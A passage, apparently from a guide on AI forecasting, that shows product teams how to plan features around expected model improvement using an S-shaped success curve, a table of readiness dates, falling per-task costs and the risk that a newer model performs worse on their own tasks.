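Product teams face the same uncertainty about dates, but they can reduce its cost by designing a feature that works at more than one level of ability. Suppose that today's best model completes 60% of a company's own test tasks. The company could sell the feature at 75% if an employee checks the results, and without the check at 90%. Assume that success follows the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a steepness of 0.1 per index point. The model then needs to improve by

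(ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40)) / 0.1 ≈ 6.9 points

to reach 75%, and by 17.9 points to reach 90%:

| Slope | Ready with checking | Ready without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points a year | 4 months | 11 months |
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 15 months |
| 10 points a year | 8 months | 22 months |

The team can start building the checked version now, since the three dates are only four months apart. The unchecked version could be ready in less than a year or in almost two, so the team shouldn't promise a date for it. The team should build a checking step that can be removed later.

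The team also needs the test tasks before the model exists. Tasks that current models fail are the most useful, because the team can use them on release day to check whether the new model has crossed the threshold. By running each new model on the same tasks, the team can also measure the steepness instead of assuming it.

High cost can delay a feature as much as limited ability can, but cost can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, level with Astra on a different general index, at about 15% of the cost per task. Over the same period, the larger model's list prices for input and output tokens fell by only 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A team might therefore develop a feature on an expensive model and wait for a cheaper one before offering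 it widely.

A newer model can also be worse for a particular product. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and described most feedback as negative. This is one commentator's judgement, but OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". A product that switched automatically to the highest-scoring model could have got worse. Teams can avoid this by keeping the old model in use until the new one passes tests on their own tasks.
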